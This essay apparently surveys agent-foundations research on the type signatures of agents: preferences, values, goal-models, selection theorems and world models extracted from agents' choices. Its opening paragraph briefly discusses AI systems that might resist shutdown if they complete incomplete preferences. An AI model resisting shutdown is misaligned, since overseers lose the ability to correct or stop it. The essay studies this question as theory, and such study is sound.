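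This matters for safety because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. If such systems tend to complete their preferences, the safeguard may not last. But the argument assumes that the members expect the same offers and can make binding agreements. The parts of a human mind, if it has them, don't reliably keep agreements, as when someone breaks a diet, so several numbers still seem to describe people better than one.

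### Reward, beliefs about values, and values

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows its own utility function, but people often don't know theirs. Someone may try something she thought she wanted and find it dull, or decide that a goal she pursued for years came from social expectations. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) starts from such experiences and distinguishes three things that "what she values" can refer to: reward, her beliefs about her values, and the values themselves. Reward is a signal in the brain, such as a pleasant taste. A belief about values is an estimate of those values, and reward is evidence that can revise it. If values have the type option → number, a belief about them is a probability distribution over functions of that type.

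In their example, a man tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. When he learns that they are ant larvae, he feels disgust and lowers his estimate of how good they are. When he hears that they are healthy, he raises it again without any new reward, because he already believes that health is valuable. He then reflects that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, whatever he valued. The disgust is therefore weak evidence about his values, so he partly reverses the reduction he made because of it.

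In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell ask what these beliefs are about. Harry Potter doesn't physically exist, but people can still learn about him and be wrong about him because the books consistently describe one boy. In the same way, a person's values exist to the extent that one consistent valuation accounts for much of her reward. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that there might be no such valuation for real people. If parenthood permanently changes her rewards, her values have changed, but if she discovers that she would always have been squeamish about trampling on others for power, only her beliefs about her values have changed. A drug rush distorts the reward signal, so it gives her no evidence about her values.

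The drug example is the weakest. As one commenter notes, some users say the drug is wonderful and they want more, and it isn't clear why their reading of the same signal is wrong. Another commenter imagines a person who loses all her reward signals and gets a device to program new ones. She would probably use it to restore her old enthusiasms, so her values would be determining her rewards. Wentworth compares her to an engineer who restores a wiped database from a backup. The database is still the normal source of truth. But the commenter had also given a more ordinary case, in which people deliberately make the things they value more rewarding. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz also argues, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, that values aren't simply the rewards of outcomes or the expected values of actions.

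### Goals as models

Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) describes goals without a utility function. Ngo suggests that a goal is "the same type of thing as a world-model", except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. An architect with a cathedral in mind can tell which changes would bring the building closer to it, but might not be able to give every possible cathedral a sensible score. Because the goal and the world-model have the same type, one can ask how far apart they are. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep".

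If a goal-model assigns probabilities to outcomes, it is already a function from outcomes to numbers, so the change of type is smaller than it looks. The goal-model adds internal structure, such as how the parts of the cathedral fit together. A commenter compares the goal-model to a program and the plain function to a table of the program's outputs, and thinks the structure would help an agent repair its goals when something they depend on, such as ghosts, turns out not to exist.

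Another commenter points to decision transformers, AI systems that predict how a game will go given that the player wins, then make the predicted moves. They play reasonably well without a utility function, but they can treat a sign of winning as a cause of it and don't reliably choose the best move. Ngo himself calls the idea inchoate because he doesn't know what a world-model is.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also argues for more structure than utility functions or preference orderings provide, partly because they don't distinguish values from other signals. Beren Millidge, who approaches values through neuroscience and machine learning, wonders whether asking for their type signature is even meaningful. He notes that people often don't know what they want, contradict themselves across situations, and change their values after a conversation. He still suggests that human values are mostly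 webs of associations between words, stored in the brain's world model and only loosely tied to innate drives such as hunger.

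## World models, and whether an agent's type can be derived

Most of the types described so far are proposals, and Wentworth hopes to replace some of them with types derived from selection theorems. Each theorem assumes part of an agent's type and a property that evolution, training or a market would favour, such as not wasting money, then derives more of the type. What we can learn about real agents from such a theorem therefore depends on how much it assumes.

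### What the coherence theorems derive

Suppose a bettor will buy or sell two tickets at 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone can sell her both for $1.20 and will owe her exactly $1 whatever the weather. She can avoid a sure loss only if her two prices add up to $1, as the probabilities of rain and no rain do. The coherence theorems extend this kind of reasoning to derive a utility function as well as probabilities.

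Besides a fixed list of bets, the theorems usually assume a resource that works like money and an agent with no internal state, meaning that its choices don't depend on how it reached its present position. Markets violate the last assumption. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes traders who together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. Depending on the trades in between, they may then be willing to trade two Apple shares for one Google share, or one for one. A utility function that depends only on the holdings can't produce both exchange rates.

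Stronger assumptions give a more specific type. Suppose people bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who maximizes expected money stakes everything on every toss and soon has nothing. Someone who maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth stakes 20% each time, and her wealth grows by about 2% per toss in the long run, faster than with any other fixed fraction. This result, the Kelly criterion, predicts that people who act as if they care about the logarithm of wealth will end up with most of the money, but it gives no reason why anyone *should* care about it.

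Real agents rarely face a neat list of bets. Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, complains that economists and AI researchers cite coherence theorems to justify utility functions over entire world states, although their agents can't bet on most of those states. The problem is worse for people, because their values take latent variables as inputs, and nobody can settle a bet on a latent variable such as how happy a stranger really is.

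Edouard Harris, a commenter, asked why this matters, since the best-known version of the theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, covers choices between lotteries, and a theorist can imagine lotteries over any outcomes. Wentworth answered that the probabilities in those lotteries then have to come from outside the theorem, so they needn't be the agent's own. That version derives only the utility function.

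Wentworth cares about this because of cases like *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists describe as modelling its surroundings and pursuing food. Anyone free to choose the probabilities and utilities can describe a rock as an expected utility maximizer too. He wants a theorem that shows in what sense the bacterium is a maximizer and the rock isn't. Actual trade-offs can distinguish the two, much as a stock's option prices reveal the probabilities that the market assigns to its future prices. Harris added that this works because traders who misprice options lose money to those who don't.

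Wentworth is right that the numbers need a source, but it isn't obvious what the bacterium's bets are. *E. coli* keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, the bacterium tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Someone still has to decide whether a tumble is a bet and, if so, what it is a bet on.

### What type a world model has

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" loosely, for predictors of what happens next, learned simulators, and systems that generate future observations and actions together. These have different types, and a model's type determines which questions it can be used to answer.

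Garrabrant's agent takes as input a model that only maps actions to outcomes, A → B. This map has no argument for observations, so whenever the agent learns something, another component has to supply a new map.

An agent with a probability distribution over variables can update it on observations, for example by raising the probability of a storm when it sees a barometer fall. But a distribution over just 30 yes-or-no variables needs a probability for each of 2^30 combinations, or about a billion. It also doesn't distinguish seeing the barometer's needle fall, which is evidence of a storm, from pushing the needle down, which doesn't cause one.

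A causal diagram makes that distinction because it records which variables directly affect which others, and how. It can also be much smaller. If no variable has more than two direct causes, 30 yes-or-no variables need at most 120 numbers. An agent can evaluate only the parts of the diagram it needs, as some programming languages compute a value only when another part of the program uses it. An agent deciding whether to take an umbrella works out only what affects getting wet. The diagram can even be infinite, with a weather variable for every future day, because the agent never evaluates all of it. One can calculate a distribution and an action map from a causal diagram, but not the diagram from the distribution, since different diagrams can give the same distribution.

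None of these types determines which variables appear in the model or what they correspond to in the world. Wentworth's proposed answer is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, for most parts of the world, a short summary captures nearly everything that has effects far away, and many different kinds of mind will use these summaries as their variables. For example, collisions in the air in one corner of a room scramble the details of individual molecules, so someone at the other end can learn little about that corner beyond facts such as its temperature and pressure.

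If this is right, a person's variable "tree" and an AI's would correspond to the same thing, which would solve the pointers problem for trees, though not for things that don't exist, such as ghosts. But Wentworth told AXRP that the structure of the world and the organization of a mind are separate matters, and that saying selection makes the mind match the world is a substantial claim. He expects selection theorems to establish it. One reason for doubt is that what counts as information "far away" depends partly on who is detecting it. A bloodhound picks up traces that people miss, so it may need variables that people lack.

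### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The natural abstraction hypothesis assumes that the agent has a world model. The Good Regulator theorem, an influential result from 1970, does not justify this assumption. It seemed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but its "model" is only a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the rule may assign the same action to every state.

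Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a much stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and rules that never change, where some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and never acts at random. Its type is (history, goal) → action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

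The theorem derives a world model of type (state, action) → probability distribution over next states. If p is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate p̂ with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof explains how to find p̂. Suppose that pulling a lever produces a token with probability 0.3, which the investigator doesn't know.

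1. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. Either it presses a red button and then gets at most k tokens from ten pulls, or it presses a blue button and then gets more than k.
2. Record which button it chooses. Nobody has to wait for the pulls.
3. Repeat for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The chance of at most two tokens is 38%, so at k = 2 a capable agent presses blue. The chance of at most three is 65%, so at k = 3 it presses red.
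4. Divide the value of k at the switch by the number of pulls. Three out of ten gives an estimate of 0.3.

More pulls give a finer estimate. With 50 pulls, the goal has depth 101, because it has one sub-goal for the button and two for each pull. If the agent's failure rate is 10%, the estimate's error is at most 0.07. At a failure rate of 90%, it is at most 0.2, so even an agent that does badly on long tasks must encode some information about its environment.

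Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that only pursue goals for the next step don't need a model. If every action has the same effects, for example, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices carry no information about those effects. Skill at one task doesn't require much knowledge either. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for a single reward contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, just enough to specify one action for each state.

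Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random environment of that size. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour and queried them with goals of various depths. The average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.171, for the least experienced agents and shallowest goals, to 0.031. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, in which case the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The agents' experience mattered more than the depth of the goals. With 500 steps of training, increasing the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, because no procedure can extract knowledge that an agent doesn't have.

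However, the test agents had explicit world models and used them to plan. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one. The only evidence for that is the theorem, which assumes the states, the actions and the agent's outer type, and derives the information in the agent's choices. It doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that any part of the agent stores it as a model. A giant table with an action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem.

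### Chance, memory and hidden facts

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and don't see the full state. For random agents, the failure rate has to be below one half. This limit is needed because, in the lever example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between red and blue can succeed half the time without knowing anything about the lever. Since no agent can do better than always succeeding, the coin-tossing agent's failure rate is at most one half.

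*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi 2026) presents its results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. It requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of tasks, which it reduces to bets. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, an agent that bets on the less likely side with probability w loses a fraction 0.75w of the best possible success rate. If its average loss on such bets is at most 3%, it bets on the less likely side at most 4% of the time. If the chance is 51%, betting on the less likely side barely lowers the success rate, so the agent needn't know which side is likelier.

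The same reasoning shows that some agents need memory. Suppose a robot faces a closed door that looks the same whichever way it came. The door is unlocked with probability 80% if the robot took the stairs and 20% if it took the lift. A robot that doesn't remember its route has to bet the same way in both cases, so its average loss is at least 37.5%. A robot that loses less must have a memory that distinguishes the two routes. Nayebi assumes that the agent has some memory that summarizes its history and derives which differences the memory must preserve.

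He also proves that an agent's choices can leave its model partly undetermined. For example, a sealed box contains a red or a blue ball, and everything the agent will ever see depends only on the colour. An agent betting at even odds makes the same choice whether it assigns red a probability of 60% or 90%. To distinguish the two cases, one can offer it a choice between betting on red and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and raise that chance until the agent switches to the lottery.

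What *would* have happened under a different action is harder to recover. Suppose two lamps each have a left and a right button, and pressing either button lights its lamp with probability 50%. In the first lamp, a hidden coin toss decides the result whichever button someone presses. In the second, the right button reverses the result of the toss. If someone presses the left button and the lamp lights, the right button would also have lit the first lamp, but not the second. An agent could choose perfectly on all of Nayebi's tasks without anyone being able to tell from its choices which lamp it has. To work out whether its action left someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, an AI needs a richer model than these theorems guarantee.

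Nayebi's most interesting result for the natural abstraction hypothesis is that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tasks and remember only what those tasks require, their memories must match up to a relabelling. The convergence is real, but it comes from the shared tasks. Agents with different tasks may keep different distinctions even in the same world, whereas Wentworth hopes that the world itself will make them agree.

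### Does behaving like an agent require being built like one?

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) asks for a theorem showing that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. The world model takes in observations and answers queries, and the search process takes in a problem and returns a plan. Apart from random noise, the rest of the system may interact with each component only through these inputs and outputs.

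Wentworth gives no credit for results that cover only behaviour, or only environments without hidden state. The theorem of Richens and colleagues has both limitations. Nayebi's theorem allows hidden state, but doesn't show that the agent's memory is separate from its planning.

Alex Flint replied with an agent whose world model would be hard to find. It starts with any plan, then repeatedly samples possible world models and adjusts the plan slightly for each one, with larger adjustments for models that fit its observations better. It should eventually reach the same plan as an agent that works out its beliefs first, but it never stores its overall beliefs anywhere. Flint's agent generally needs more computation, and he suggests that the most efficient version might have to separate working out beliefs from planning. A successful theorem will therefore probably have to assume some limit on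 computation, memory or size.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) limits a system's size to exclude look-up tables, which list an action for every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations per step, a table for 20 steps needs about two million rows. Altair also requires varied environments, because if all of them were mazes without loops, the simple rule "follow the left wall" would always succeed. He hopes for a theorem that gives a minimum for how agent-like a system's structure is, based on its length, running time and performance.

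The wiki page *Agent structure problem* calls the problem a "pre-formal conjecture" and traces it to a 2019 post by Garrabrant. Altair says it isn't yet a conjecture, because he has given most of the objects only type signatures. For example, he has not yet defined "degree of agent structure". His set-up also treats agent and environment as separate, so it leaves out the problems Demski and Garrabrant raise about agents that are part of their world.

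Wentworth has several reasons to expect that an agent's type can be derived. Training can settle a choice in advance only if the same choice works in every environment. When the best action depends on facts the system will learn after training, it has to choose then, which favours some kind of search. He also cites simulations in which systems evolved to be modular when their goals varied in a modular way.

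One of his mathematical arguments doesn't work, though. He argues that selection tends to find broad peaks, where designs still do well after small changes, and that modular designs have broader peaks. For two parameters with curvatures a and b and an interaction c, he measures breadth by the determinant ab − c² and concludes that the peak is broadest when c is small. But a smaller determinant means a broader peak, so by this measure interactions between the parts make a peak broader. If a and b are both 1, raising c from 0 to 0.8 lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.36 and makes the region of nearly optimal designs two-thirds larger.

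With AI agents built on language models, it isn't clear where to look for the structure. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides these agents into a learned model, which produces text, and an engineered runtime, the ordinary software around it. The runtime turns the model's text into actions, as Robot C's missing component would have done. It also stores memories, sets permissions, and determines when to retry or stop. The model gets this information only when the runtime writes it into the prompt, and small changes in format can change the whole system's behaviour.

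In Nayebi's door example, if the runtime records the robot's route and includes it in the prompt, the system as a whole passes the memory test. Someone who searched only the network would miss this memory, because the network keeps no record of its own. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treats the boundary between network and runtime as a design choice. Developers can leave more control to people and external software, which makes oversight easier, or train the model to handle more of it, which may make the agent more robust but harder to audit.

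### Choosing a type for human preferences

A commenter on Wentworth's original post doubted that selection theorems would settle disagreements about how to describe people's preferences. Suppose one researcher wants to use a ranking of actions, and another wants to use a utility function, along with the world model it depends on and a statement of where it applies. The commenter asked how a theorem would help them decide, and suspected that researchers would choose whichever description suited their purpose.

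Wentworth replied that both researchers could learn from the theorems what kind of object preferences are. Each could then use that object to calculate the description they preferred and work out where it was a poor approximation. He argued that "we don't get to arbitrarily choose the type signature", because a description that doesn't suit the system will be misleading. For example, if someone's commute takes either 20 minutes or an hour, depending on traffic, the average of 40 minutes doesn't match any actual journey.

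This is a good argument against choosing a type purely for convenience, but it needs a theorem that applies to people, which doesn't exist yet. Wentworth himself thinks the coherence theorems fail to describe humans because of their hidden assumptions. He hopes better theorems will also show how values relate to the brain, so that researchers can learn about values from the brain's structure as well as from behaviour.

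Rohin Shah had argued that coherence alone doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, but he thought the programme could plausibly improve predictions about AI systems or methods for inferring human values. He was more excited about studying particular ways advanced AI might be developed, though he expected selection theorems to be more useful than other kinds of alignment research he had seen proposed.
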